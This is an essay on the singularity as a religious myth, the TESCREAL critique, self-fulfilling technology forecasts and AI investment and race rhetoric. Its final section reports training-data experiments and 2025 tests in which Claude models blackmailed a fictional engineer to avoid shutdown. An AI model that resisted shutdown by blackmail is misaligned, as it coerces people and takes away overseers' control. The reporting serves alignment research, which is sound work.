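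A temporary delay can still be useful. Dafoe gives the example of the seat belt, which engineers could have invented before the car and had ready when cars became common. By analogy, developers could use extra years to learn how to control AI systems before those systems become dangerous. Supporters call this idea differential technological development, and Dafoe considers it very important but hard to apply. Someone has to identify two paths that are both open and predict which will turn out better. Slowing the most capable systems while safety research continues requires less foresight than most such plans, because nobody has to pick a new technology. But the slowdown must last long enough for the research to succeed, and two weeks is a very short time for that.

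## The singularity as myth and religious story

Kurzweil calls the singularity "our destiny", which is a stronger claim than competition between companies or countries could establish. Scholars of religion think this language comes from an old story about the end of the world, and that people who look forward to the singularity are retelling it with computers in the place of God.

These scholars use "myth" much as the historian of religion Mircea Eliade did, for a story that takes people out of ordinary life and connects them with something sacred. Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) calls it a mistake to ask whether Kurzweil's idea is "true". On this view, the prophecies of science fiction fail as predictions but show what their writers think about human beings.

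Kurzweil publishes dates for his predictions and insists that his conclusions are scientific, so it is still fair to ask whether he is right, even if we read the singularity as a myth.

### Four motifs and two endings

Petr Mareš, a Czech scholar of digital culture, gives the fullest recent reading of this kind in *Technological Singularity* (2026). He finds four motifs that the singularity shares with older myths:

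- prophecy, in which someone foretells the event
- a crisis of identity, as humans lose their special position
- a threshold, where people are no longer what they were and not yet what they will be
- salvation, when they leave their biological limits behind

The third motif comes from the anthropologist Victor Turner, who studied the middle stage of rites of passage, when an initiate is no longer a child but not yet an adult. Mareš also sees a departure from the myths of eternal return that Eliade described, in which time is cyclical, because the singularity ends history for good.

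The story has two endings, which Mareš calls "AI paradise" and "cyber-apocalypse". In the first, tiny robots repair damaged cells, clean energy is plentiful, and people return to a kind of Eden. In the second, humanity loses control of its machines and dies out, as in Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose goal of making paper clips leads it to turn the whole universe, including people, into them. Mareš borrows the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's idea that cultures think in pairs of opposites, and argues that each ending makes the other more believable. This is plausible, since a machine powerful enough to end death could presumably also wipe out humanity.

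Religion News Service quotes the writer Adam Becker as saying that those who predict destruction "serve the same interests" as those who predict salvation. That claim is harder to accept about Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a ban that would end the leading AI companies' main business.

Yudkowsky has told the singularity story with both endings, paradise and apocalypse. As a teenager in 1996, he called reaching the singularity the "interim meaning of life" and wanted it to come sooner. Mareš places his later warnings on "the opposite side of the barricade" but still within the same myth. Yudkowsky may instead have changed his mind about a factual question, whether a superintelligence would be benevolent without special effort from its makers. His use of both endings is compatible with either explanation.

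Mareš guesses that the most probable future lies somewhere between the two extremes, but nothing in his analysis supports this. When Edward Jenner introduced vaccination, some people feared it would give patients the features of cows and others hoped it would end smallpox, which it eventually did.

Mareš's four motifs are also very general. *The Technological Singularity* (Stephens, 2015), a study of the singularity as ideology, finds that the singularity has the same shape as classical Marxism, which also leads history to a final utopia. Marx foretold a revolution in which the old classes would lose their place, then a transitional state that would give way to a classless society. Both stories may descend from Christianity, as some historians believe, or almost any account of total change may have a prophecy, a crisis, a transition and an outcome. Mareš offers no way to tell these possibilities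 apart, so his reading shows that the singularity can be told as a myth, but not where the story came from.

### Four kinds of evidence

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that Western technology has been partly a religious project since the Middle Ages. The ninth-century philosopher John Scotus Erigena taught that the practical arts belonged to humanity's original likeness to God, and later writers hoped that practising them would help restore what Adam had lost in the Fall. Noble traced this hope through Francis Bacon to the people who worked on nuclear weapons, spaceflight and artificial intelligence.

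His evidence is what inventors and their supporters wrote about their own purposes. It shows that religious hopes often accompanied invention, but it is weaker evidence that they caused it, because for centuries educated Europeans justified nearly everything they did in religious language. Monasteries also had practical reasons to build watermills, such as the need for flour.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compares early Jewish and Christian apocalypses with a genre of popular science led by Moravec and Kurzweil, which he named "Apocalyptic AI." In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) writes that the ancient texts share three elements: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019)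 add a fourth, a universe divided in two. Their ancient examples include the Book of Revelation and two Jewish works, 2 Baruch and 4 Ezra.

Geraci draws much of the modern half of his comparison from Moravec's books. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of a person's death. He expected machines to give people a comfortable life on Earth at first, and later a life as uploaded minds, copies of the contents of their brains running on computers. Geraci compares this sequence to Revelation, in which Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the old world ends and the New Jerusalem replaces it. Moravec also thought that future minds could "resurrect" the dead by simulating them. Kurzweil made the religious theme explicit, describing his work as a "spiritual quest" and writing that people need a new religion.

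*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) adds a comparison with Japan. If religion shapes how people imagine robots, people in a country with different religions should imagine them differently. In the early days of industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when the machines arrived at a factory. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Geraci finds Japanese stories in which robots join human life as partners, without anyone having to escape the body. The comparison is suggestive, but Japan differs from the United States in much besides religion, and Japanese fiction also includes the manga *Ghost in the Shell*, whose heroine merges with an artificial mind.

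In *Virtual Immortality* (2021), Oliver Krüger traces the history of the belief that a person could go on living as software. This belief makes sense only to someone who already thinks of a person as a pattern of information, as Moravec and Kurzweil do. For them, a perfect copy is as good as the original. Krüger points out that the copy might be a different person, in which case the original still dies.

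Mind uploading resembles Christian belief less than it first appears to. Christians traditionally expect God to raise the body, while uploading discards it. Mareš points out that a digital self would survive only as long as someone maintained the equipment. Geraci and Robinson cite the theologian Noreen Herzfeld, who found that most Christian ideas of transcendence conflict with what advocates of digital immortality promise.

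The anthropologist Beth Singler attended a two-day transhumanist conference of about sixty people at a British university, where a speaker urged the audience to work on "phasing out suffering". When she told one group that their search for an ultimate ethical truth sounded rather like talk about God, they strongly denied it.

She also studied LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded to improve human reasoning. In 2010 a member known as Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible and failed to help build it. Yudkowsky banned the topic and said that the post had caused some readers "actual psychological damage". Some members found the threat familiar from Sunday school. Singler concludes that anxiety underlies both the hopes of the conference and the fears on the forum. She also notes the tension between such groups' open atheism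 and their return to religious themes.

Fieldwork can show how people live with a belief, which texts alone can't. But two groups are a small sample, and an episode famous for its strangeness is probably a poor guide to ordinary members. Singler shows that anxiety and belief occur together, but people who had concluded on good grounds that AI was dangerous would be anxious too.

### Where the match fails

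Berliner Gazette's *Artificial Revelations* quotes Geraci's strongest claim, that the promises of Apocalyptic AI are "almost identical" to those of the Jewish and Christian traditions. The table compares the features he identifies, and two others, with the views of Yudkowsky and Soares.

| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division | Good and evil | Mind and body | None |
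| What is wrong now | Good people suffer | Bodies learn slowly and die | Companies are building what they can't control |
| Who brings the end | God | Evolution and technology | AI developers |
| New world | God's kingdom | A universe of thinking machines | None for humans |
| New bodies | Glorified, angelic | Uploaded minds | None |
| Can people prevent it? | No | No | Yes, by treaty |

Moravec's and Kurzweil's accounts match on most rows, but they leave out judgement. In Revelation, God punishes the wicked and rewards those they persecuted, while Kurzweil's future has no such judgement. The match is also partly due to how Geraci chose his texts, since he defined the genre by its promises. He notes that even within the genre, Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies, and David Levy doesn't say clearly what will happen to human minds. Good's 1965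 paper describes an intelligence explosion without uploaded minds.

Forecasts of extinction fit the religious story poorly because they promise no new world. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) rejects the comparison partly because Christian movements that expected the Last Judgement were waiting for a permanent utopia, whereas people who fear AI expect destruction. In contrast, *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) places the predictions of today's "doomers" beside a list of dates on which people expected the world to end.

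Yudkowsky and Soares could instead be compared to Jonah, who told the people of Nineveh that their city would fall in forty days. They repented, and the city survived. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise want their warning to prevent the disaster it predicts. But this example makes the method of matching forecasts to religious stories look too easy, because religions have produced so many stories that a patient reader can find a match for nearly any forecast.

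Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, call AI a millenarian project, one that awaits a final transformation, because its ultimate goal always seems to lie in the future. In 2026, Altman and Musk announced that the singularity is here, which ought to count against the comparison. But their claim also has a religious parallel in realised eschatology, the doctrine that the kingdom of God has already begun. If predictions that the singularity is coming and claims that it has arrived both confirm that it is a religion, neither is strong evidence for that view.

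### The TESCREAL thesis

Syed Mustafa Ali, who contributed to the symposium that Geraci and Robinson introduce, objects that Geraci's comparison leaves out race and colonialism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make discrimination and power central to their own account, which they published in 2024. They invented the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they regard as one interconnected ideology:

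- transhumanism, which seeks to overcome human limits through technology
- extropianism and cosmism, which look forward to new kinds of minds spreading through space
- singularitarianism, the expectation of superhuman intelligence fairly soon
- rationalism, here meaning the community around Yudkowsky
- effective altruism, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future

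Gebru and Torres argue that this ideology drives the effort to build AGI and that its values come from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement, which tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. They say racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI. In their view, companies talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid answering for systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power.

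Transhumanism has one real historical link to eugenics in the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. But Globaia, which has turned the thesis into a guide for general readers, dates the organised movement to the late 1980s, a generation later. Eugenics also had supporters across the political spectrum in the early twentieth century. John Maynard Keynes was a director of the same society, and the committed eugenicists Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher founded much of modern statistics. Few people would say that a government running a Keynesian deficit, or a doctor testing a drug with Fisher's methods, is therefore continuing a eugenic project.

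Gebru and Torres could reply that some of the attitudes survived along with the ideas. Showing this would take evidence about the people now building AI, such as whom they hire, whom their systems harm and what they say about human worth. The connection to eugenics is closest in the measurement of intelligence, because Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also pioneered attempts to rank people by mental ability. This history is a good reason to examine any single scale of intelligence closely, but Chollet's and Kelly's objections to such a scale don't depend on it.

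Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, raises a separate objection to the grouping, which is that people who share assumptions can disagree about almost everything else. Brennan agrees that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions that an outsider might miss, such as that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. But a medieval peasant might have trouble telling Republicans from Democrats, because both believe in elections. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cost lives. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live for ever or settle other planets.

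Globaia concedes that not everyone linked to these movements holds all the views, and presents the thesis as a claim about what drives the race to AGI. This claim is more defensible, but it does not easily account for Yudkowsky, who belongs to several of the seven movements and campaigns against the race. A survey could test the rest of the grouping. The thesis would be much stronger if AI developers who believe in a coming singularity were also more likely to be longtermists and transhumanists and to hold disabled people in contempt. If these views were not correlated, "TESCREAL" would mostly describe who reads whose work.

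Brennan also thinks much of the quarrel is about facts. Whether someone gives AI priority over climate change depends on whether they expect it to threaten human survival within thirty years, whatever they think about future generations. A reader could likewise agree with the recommendation in *The TESCREAL Bundle* without knowing anything about the history of eugenics. Jaiswal (2025), summarizing the paper, explains that Gebru and Torres object to building systems whose uses nobody has defined and want researchers to work on specific tasks for which they can develop safety rules.

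### From resemblance to error

Some critics conclude that the singularity won't happen because it resembles a religious belief. In *Engineering Prophecies* (2018), Geraci writes that the religious parallels "call into question the likelihood of transcendent machines". He argues that no apocalyptic vision has come true so far, so there is little reason to believe the latest one. But he admits that Moravec and Kurzweil, unlike a prophet relying on a dream, can point to measurable technical progress.

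Raw Story's *The right-wing politics of the 'Singularity'* (2018) more bluntly described the singularity as a church for engineers and said that belief in even "mildly human-like AI" required considerable delusion. Less than five years later, millions of people were conversing with ChatGPT. Geraci's doubts have held up better on uploading, since nobody is close to copying a human mind. The comparison to religion applies to both human-like AI and uploading, so it did not help predict which would turn out to be wrong.

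The genetic fallacy is judging a belief by its origin instead of the reasons for it. For example, the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the Big Bang theory partly because it reminded him of Genesis. Georges Lemaître, who first proposed that the universe began from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. Despite the obvious resemblance to Genesis, Lemaître was right that the universe is expanding.

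A critic can avoid the fallacy by arguing only that people's agreement is poor evidence for a belief they hold because it comforts or excites them. The belief may still be true. Suppose that 80 per cent of well-informed people would believe in the singularity if it were coming, and 20 per cent if it weren't. Someone who starts out 50 per cent confident and learns that a randomly chosen member of this group is a believer should become 80 per cent confident. Now suppose that 60 per cent would believe in it regardless of the evidence, and that the others respond to evidence as before. Believers would make up 92 per cent of the group if the singularity were coming and 68 per cent if it weren't, so learning the same thing should raise the person's confidence only to about 58 per cent.

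This example assumes that wishful thinking only adds believers, so a sceptic's opinion doesn't need to be discounted. But real sceptics may also be influenced by what they wish were true. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that people resist the idea of thinking machines because they like to believe that humans are superior, and he thought this feeling might be especially strong among intellectuals. If he was right, a sceptic's opinion would need to be discounted too.

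The argument also needs evidence that people believe in the singularity because it comforts them. If a wish to escape death set the dates, forecasters would tend to place the singularity just within their own lifetimes. Kurzweil fits this pattern, since he would be 97 in 2045 and has taken great care to live that long. Chalmers fits it less well, since he thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100, when he would be in his 130s. A few cases are weak evidence either way. People who expect extinction can hardly find it comforting, although they may find it exciting to live at what they see as the most important moment in history.

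Even a successful debunking would weaken only evidence based on opinion. It adds another reason for caution about expert surveys with selective samples, but METR's time horizons don't depend on what the reader hopes for.

### The charge of faith

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) find no support for the singularity in reason or observation, and conclude that its believers are fideists, people whose belief rests on faith alone. They add that religious thinkers such as Descartes and Leibniz regarded fideism as little more than wishful thinking. They developed the argument in a 2012 chapter with Paul Bello. At about the same time, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot asked whether the promise of software immortality was science or faith, and compared it with older doctrines of resurrection.

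This charge isn't an example of the genetic fallacy, but it depends on the claim that there is no evidence. Chalmers had published a detailed argument from premises the year before. Thorstad rejects one of those premises, but someone persuaded by a flawed argument is mistaken, which is different from relying on faith. The charge is also weaker now than in 2011, when nobody could measure how much AI was speeding up AI research, because METR and others have at least begun to measure it. It remains fair against confident claims that go far beyond the evidence, including Kurzweil's prediction that the universe will wake up.

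Vinge treated the singularity as a hypothesis rather than an article of faith. In a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", he described several futures without one and suggested that programmers might never work out how to write the software. Kurzweil has said that being a "Singularitarian" is a matter of understanding, not faith. The Guardian's *God in the Machine* reports that many transhumanists see themselves as heirs of the Enlightenment and that most are atheists. These self-descriptions can't settle whether the belief is religious, since Singler's subjects denied the religious parallel just as firmly. Brennan doesn't mind the label, arguing that atheists have long looked for purpose in improving this world and that if this makes a community a religion, Brennan is in favour of religion.

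### The story of endless false alarms

Critics also tell a story, in which each generation predicts the end of the world and the world doesn't end. A Palladium essay tells it at length, listing nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as threats that were each supposed to destroy civilisation, as AI is now. "It seems the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply," it says. The essay dates the first popular fear of this kind to the years after the First World War, when writers across the West worried that increasingly powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. An earlier fear, in the 1860s, that Britain would run out of coal had troubled intellectuals but hardly anyone else.

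This story has the marks of a myth in the scholars' sense. It gives people a picture of the world as stable and a model of sensible behavior, which is to stay calm while others panic. It is also comforting, so the debunking argument applies to it. As with the singularity, none of this makes it false, and the list of failed predictions is long and mostly accurate.

The list is less informative than it looks. It could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Some of the alarms also changed what happened. The fears after 1918 helped to produce the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships for over a decade. Scientists warned in the 1970s that certain gases would destroy the ozone layer, in 1987 governments agreed to phase them out, and the layer is recovering. The absence of a nuclear war so far doesn't show that the risk was imaginary.

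Someone who knew only that twenty alarms had been false could estimate the chance that the next one is real with Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of true alarms and two to the total. The result is 1 in 22. That is low enough to justify ignoring a forecast about a new phone, but not one about human extinction.

Palladium accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately from the pattern. The pattern also depends on which predictions one counts. The singularity looks like one more failed apocalypse in a list of them, but it looks more likely to arrive when compared with machines that people predicted long before anyone could build them, such as Moon rockets and computers that beat chess champions.

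## How stories and forecasts shape expectations, investment and rivalry

Warnings about ozone depletion helped prevent the damage they described. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts, if people believe it and act on it. Both effects matter for the singularity because the audience for predictions of superhuman machines includes people who could build, fund or ban them.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

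The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. In his main example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash. Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the start, which makes it hard to apply to technology, where nobody knows what would have happened without the prediction. The looser term "self-fulfilling forecast" covers any forecast that helps to cause what it predicts because people act on it.

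Merton had already described the opposite effect, the self-defeating forecast, in 1936. Marx predicted that capitalism would concentrate wealth and make workers poorer. Merton argued that socialists who spread this prediction helped workers to organise, which slowed the trend. Afterwards, a self-defeating forecast can be hard to distinguish from one that was wrong all along. In the 1990s engineers warned that computers storing the year as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. The world spent some $300 billion on repairs and very little went wrong. But Italy and other countries that did much less also had few problems, so the repairs may not be the reason.

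Most forecasts influence events less than a rumour that causes a bank run. Suppose a technology has a 10 per cent chance of arriving by some date if nobody believes in it, and belief attracts investment that can raise that chance by as much as 30 percentage points. If people assign it a probability of b, the real chance is 0.1 + 0.3b. When everyone is 90 per cent confident, the real chance is 37 per cent, which is nearly four times what it would be without belief but still far below what people expect. The only forecast that stays accurate when everyone accepts it is about 14 per cent.

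A warning can make the disaster it predicts less likely. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 0.8 − 0.6b, where b is the publicly forecast chance. A forecast of 80 per cent would reduce the actual chance to 32 per cent, while a forecast of 50 per cent would be correct. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that there is often a forecast that remains correct after people react to it, but a forecaster can find it only by knowing how they will react.

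Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, who helped to found the sociology of expectations, studied how promises about technology become requirements in engineering. Once enough people accept a promise that a technology will do something useful, fulfilling it becomes a requirement, with budgets and deadlines, and a firm that ignores it risks falling behind. In 1998 they described how scattered work on filters became "membrane technology", a field that funders could support because it now had a name and an expected future. In 2006 Mads Borup, van Lente and two colleagues reviewed this research and noted that people far from the laboratory are often more confident than the researchers, who see the difficulties every day, and that high hopes frequently end in disappointment.

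A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared picture, backed by institutions, of a desirable or feared future reached through technology. It is broader than an expectation about one device. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the idea in 2009 by comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American institutions presented the state as containing a dangerous technology, while South Korean institutions presented nuclear power as a means of national development. This difference helps explain how each country regulated and debated reactors, though not why the reactors worked.

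### Moore's Law as a target

Moore's Law is the standard example of a self-fulfilling forecast in technology, but Mollick (2006) shows that Moore's original argument was about cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of making it, but also raises the chance that a flaw in the silicon will ruin it, so at any time there is a number of components that minimizes the cost per component. Moore plotted that number for a few years and, from five points, projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

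Moore's projection proved quite accurate. In 1975 he predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years. He expected a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, to use up the gains from cleverer circuit layout by about 1980. But these memories were too sensitive to natural background radiation, and the slowdown came almost immediately. Others later quoted a doubling time of 18 months. The chips on the graph also changed, and by the early 1980s the law described memory chips, which were denser than microprocessors. Mollick concludes that several laws replaced one another, and that the revisions made them look like a single accurate prediction.

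This weakens the claim that the forecast fulfilled itself, since people had adjusted it to fit the industry. Between revisions, though, firms did aim at it. According to the Computer History Museum's *2015*, Moore first wanted to persuade customers to use the most advanced chips, and manufacturers came to treat his law as a benchmark for staying ahead of competitors. From the 1990s the industry published formal roadmaps that set out what each generation of chips would need. A new generation requires printing machines, chemicals and design software from different suppliers at about the same time, and a supplier that is two years early or late has no customers. A shared date solves this problem, even if it began as a guess.

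The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in the 1990s that technological trends often persist because people expect them to and invest accordingly. In a passage that Mollick quotes, MacKenzie also complained that hardly anyone had studied what caused the Moore's Law pattern.

The main rival explanation is the learning curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. The chip executive Wally Rhines defends this explanation in a passage quoted in Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. If total output x grows as e^(gt) and cost is proportional to x^(−b), then cost falls exponentially over time, as e^(−bgt), even if nobody is aiming at a target. Solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing have all become exponentially cheaper without anything as famous as Moore's Law to guide them.

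These cases are good evidence that exponential progress doesn't require a prophecy. Bits&Chips goes further and concludes that even Soviet engineers cut off from the West would have followed such a curve, but the Soviet industry copied Western chips, so that claim is untested. The learning curve also doesn't explain why output grows. Chip makers build factories years before they can sell the chips, because they expect demand to keep growing. So expectations probably explain much of the pace and regularity of Moore's Law, but much less of why smaller transistors were possible.

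Around 2000, Intel expected its processors to reach 10 gigahertz and had strong reasons to pursue that speed, but heat prevented it. The company cancelled a 4-gigahertz model in 2004, and twenty years later the fastest desktop chips ran at about 6 gigahertz. Intel and its rivals put several processors on each chip instead. A target can ensure that engineers look for a solution and have the money to develop it, but physical limits can still prevent them from succeeding.

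### Belief and money in AI

The clearest evidence that belief in superintelligence affected AI development comes from the founding of AI companies. In a May 2015 email, later made public in Musk's lawsuit, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. OpenAI launched that December, so the belief that AI was inevitable had produced another competitor.

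DeepMind's founders met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. In 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the timing of these events supports his claim. Fisher and Severini add that Altman, Musk, Thiel and Bill Gates all endorsed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about how a superintelligent machine might destroy humanity. Warnings meant to prevent the development of dangerous AI seem to have helped bring it about.

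O'Sullivan generalizes this in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He argues that investors fund AI because AGI seems near, researchers join the companies because the future seems to be there, and governments delay regulation to avoid handicapping their own firms. Other kinds of AI research are left short of resources, which leaves fewer alternatives to the predicted future. He also says that a forecast of five to twenty years suits the companies because it is close enough to justify spending now and distant enough to postpone accountability. These claims are plausible, but he doesn't test them. The claim about timing fits 2026 poorly, since Altman and Musk now say that the singularity is here.

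Spending on data centres is harder to link to forecasts of a singularity. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on capital equipment in 2025, much of it for AI. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10 per cent return, it has to bring in about $105 billion a year after running costs. That was several times the combined sales of OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. The spending therefore relies on a forecast, but possibly only one of ordinary sales. Data centres also run advertising, search and other companies' software, so they could pay for themselves even if no machine becomes more intelligent than a person.

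Executives have justified spending on AI by pointing both to future superintelligence and to current demand. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being late to superintelligence would be worse. Microsoft told investors that customers wanted more computing power than it could supply, which is a reason to invest even for someone who doesn't expect superintelligence.

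High expectations and national rivalry also drove an earlier AI boom, in the 1980s. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason, and the United States and Britain, afraid of losing the lead, responded with large programmes of their own. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and the Japanese project ended in 1992 without producing the machines it had promised. Much of the money left the field when the results disappointed.

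Belief probably explains why anyone funded AGI companies in 2010 or 2015, when they had little to sell. AI companies now have paying customers, and revenue and better models more likely explain why spending has since grown so large, although belief may still affect how far ahead of demand companies build. A fall in AI revenue would help to separate the two explanations, because companies driven by sales would cut their budgets in proportion rather than keep building for years.

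Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is. They conclude that recognising how uncertain AGI remains would give governments more room to influence its development. The founding of OpenAI supports the first step of their argument, that belief leads to competition. But belief alone cannot make AGI certain in the way that panic alone can make a bank fail in Merton's example, because AGI also has to be buildable with the methods and resources available. Japan's programme showed that a determined effort can fall short.

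Companies can compete to build AGI without believing that it's inevitable. A company that gave AGI a 5 per cent chance and valued it at $10 trillion could justify spending $500 billion, if the money guaranteed that the company would capture the full value of any AGI that was built. Persuading executives that AGI is possible rather than inevitable might therefore change their behaviour very little. It could matter more for legislators, who have less reason to regulate a technology if they think regulation can't affect it.

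### Talk of a race

A false belief that a rival is ahead can also help start a real arms race. In the 1960 American election campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles. The United States still went on to deploy about a thousand, and the Soviet Union then built a comparable force.

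Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh applied this kind of reasoning to AI in 2018. They distinguished the dangers of a race for strategic advantage, such as neglecting safety, from those of someone winning it and those of merely talking about one. Talk of a race can make cooperation look naive and start a race that was not already under way. They suggested presenting AI as a shared project instead.

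In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-scale programme to reach AGI first. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that there was little evidence that China's government was racing for superintelligence. Chinese policy put more weight on using AI throughout the economy. Some Chinese companies were aiming for AGI, including DeepSeek, according to its founder, but that is weak evidence of a national programme.

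If Ó hÉigeartaigh was right in 2025, an American crash programme might have created the rival it was meant to beat. His argument weakens as Chinese developers approach the frontier, because talk of a race becomes more accurate. OpenAI paused training in 2026, and Washington and Beijing agreed to hold talks, while the race rhetoric continued, so O'Sullivan goes too far when he says that such rhetoric rules out any genuine pause.

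### What the public imagines

Most people first encounter superhuman machines in films and novels. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal sorted the visions of AI in about 300 fictional and non-fictional works into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope to live much longer but fear losing their humanity, and they hope for freedom from work but fear becoming useless. They hope machines will satisfy their desires but fear they will stop needing one another. They also hope for power over their enemies but fear the machines will rise up against them.

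With Kate Coughlan, the two researchers surveyed 1,078 people in Britain about these eight visions. Respondents were more excited than concerned about only two of them, an easier life and a longer one. When asked to explain what AI was, a quarter described robots. Many felt they had no influence over its development, and some thought it would go ahead whatever anyone did. People can therefore believe that AI's development is inevitable even if they expect to gain nothing from it.

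The survey shows how people feel about familiar stories, but not whether the stories caused those feelings. In 2018 Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reported that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may have increased their opposition, or people who already disliked such weapons may have preferred those films. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 56 per cent of AI experts, but only 17 per cent of American adults, expected AI to be good for the country over the next twenty years. Both groups grew up with *The Terminator*, so films alone can't easily account for the gap. Experts know more about AI, and many of them also earn their living from it. To measure the effect of stories, researchers would have to assign people different stories at random and check weeks later whether their expectations still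 differed.

### AI stories in training data

Researchers can run that kind of experiment on language models because they control the training data. Text from the internet includes a great deal of writing about machines that deceive and overthrow people. If a model learns from this writing how an AI is supposed to behave, the stories could help produce the danger they describe.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of computer-written documents about AI systems facing a high-stakes choice. In one model's documents the AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well. The researchers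 then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the harmful one. The scenarios were in two sets, and the added documents covered the situations in only one of them.

| Training text | Matched questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

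Good examples had a large effect, even on questions that the documents had not covered, while bad examples had a small effect only on the questions covered. A model picking at random between two options would choose the harmful one half the time, so 45 and 51 per cent are both close to guessing. The filtered model is the best evidence that existing writing does harm, but the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI as well as frightening stories, so the result doesn't show which kind was responsible.

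Companies train their models further before releasing them. After such training, and with an instruction to be helpful and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary one. The model trained on bad examples throughout now also did better than the ordinary one, though some versions trained on them only near the end still did worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to recognise bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Their models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and they did only one run of each, so chance may explain some of the differences.

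OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an attempt to repeat the result on a larger model, similar to its o4-mini. The researchers used 230,000 of the same documents of each kind, then trained the models to reason about mathematics and code. On the original questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In realistic conversations, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples behaved about equally well overall, and at least as well as one trained on neither. On tasks, all three had similar average scores. OpenAI suggests that any documents about AI safety may make the subject more prominent to a model, whether the stories end well or badly. It also says it may have used too few documents.

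In tests in 2025, some of Anthropic's Claude models blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic attributed the behaviour mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation (Ars Technica, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, 2026). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent after training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

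The experiment doesn't establish that bad stories about AI caused the blackmail. Adding good stories helped, but they could have helped whatever the cause, and nobody removed the bad ones to see whether the blackmail stopped. Kutasov and colleagues themselves blame a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations and had not prepared it to act on its own. They think the model then reverted to patterns from its earlier training text, most likely science fiction. In related tests, they reduced misbehaviour from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent without stories about AI, by training Claude on conversations in which it advised people on their own ethical dilemmas.

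Later training can also override what a model has read. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by a charter of fair rules or by the lowest price. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both principles gave the same answer. When the two conflicted in a test, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. The researchers repeated the second stage with only 164 of the examples changed to favour the lower price, and the figure fell to 13 per cent.

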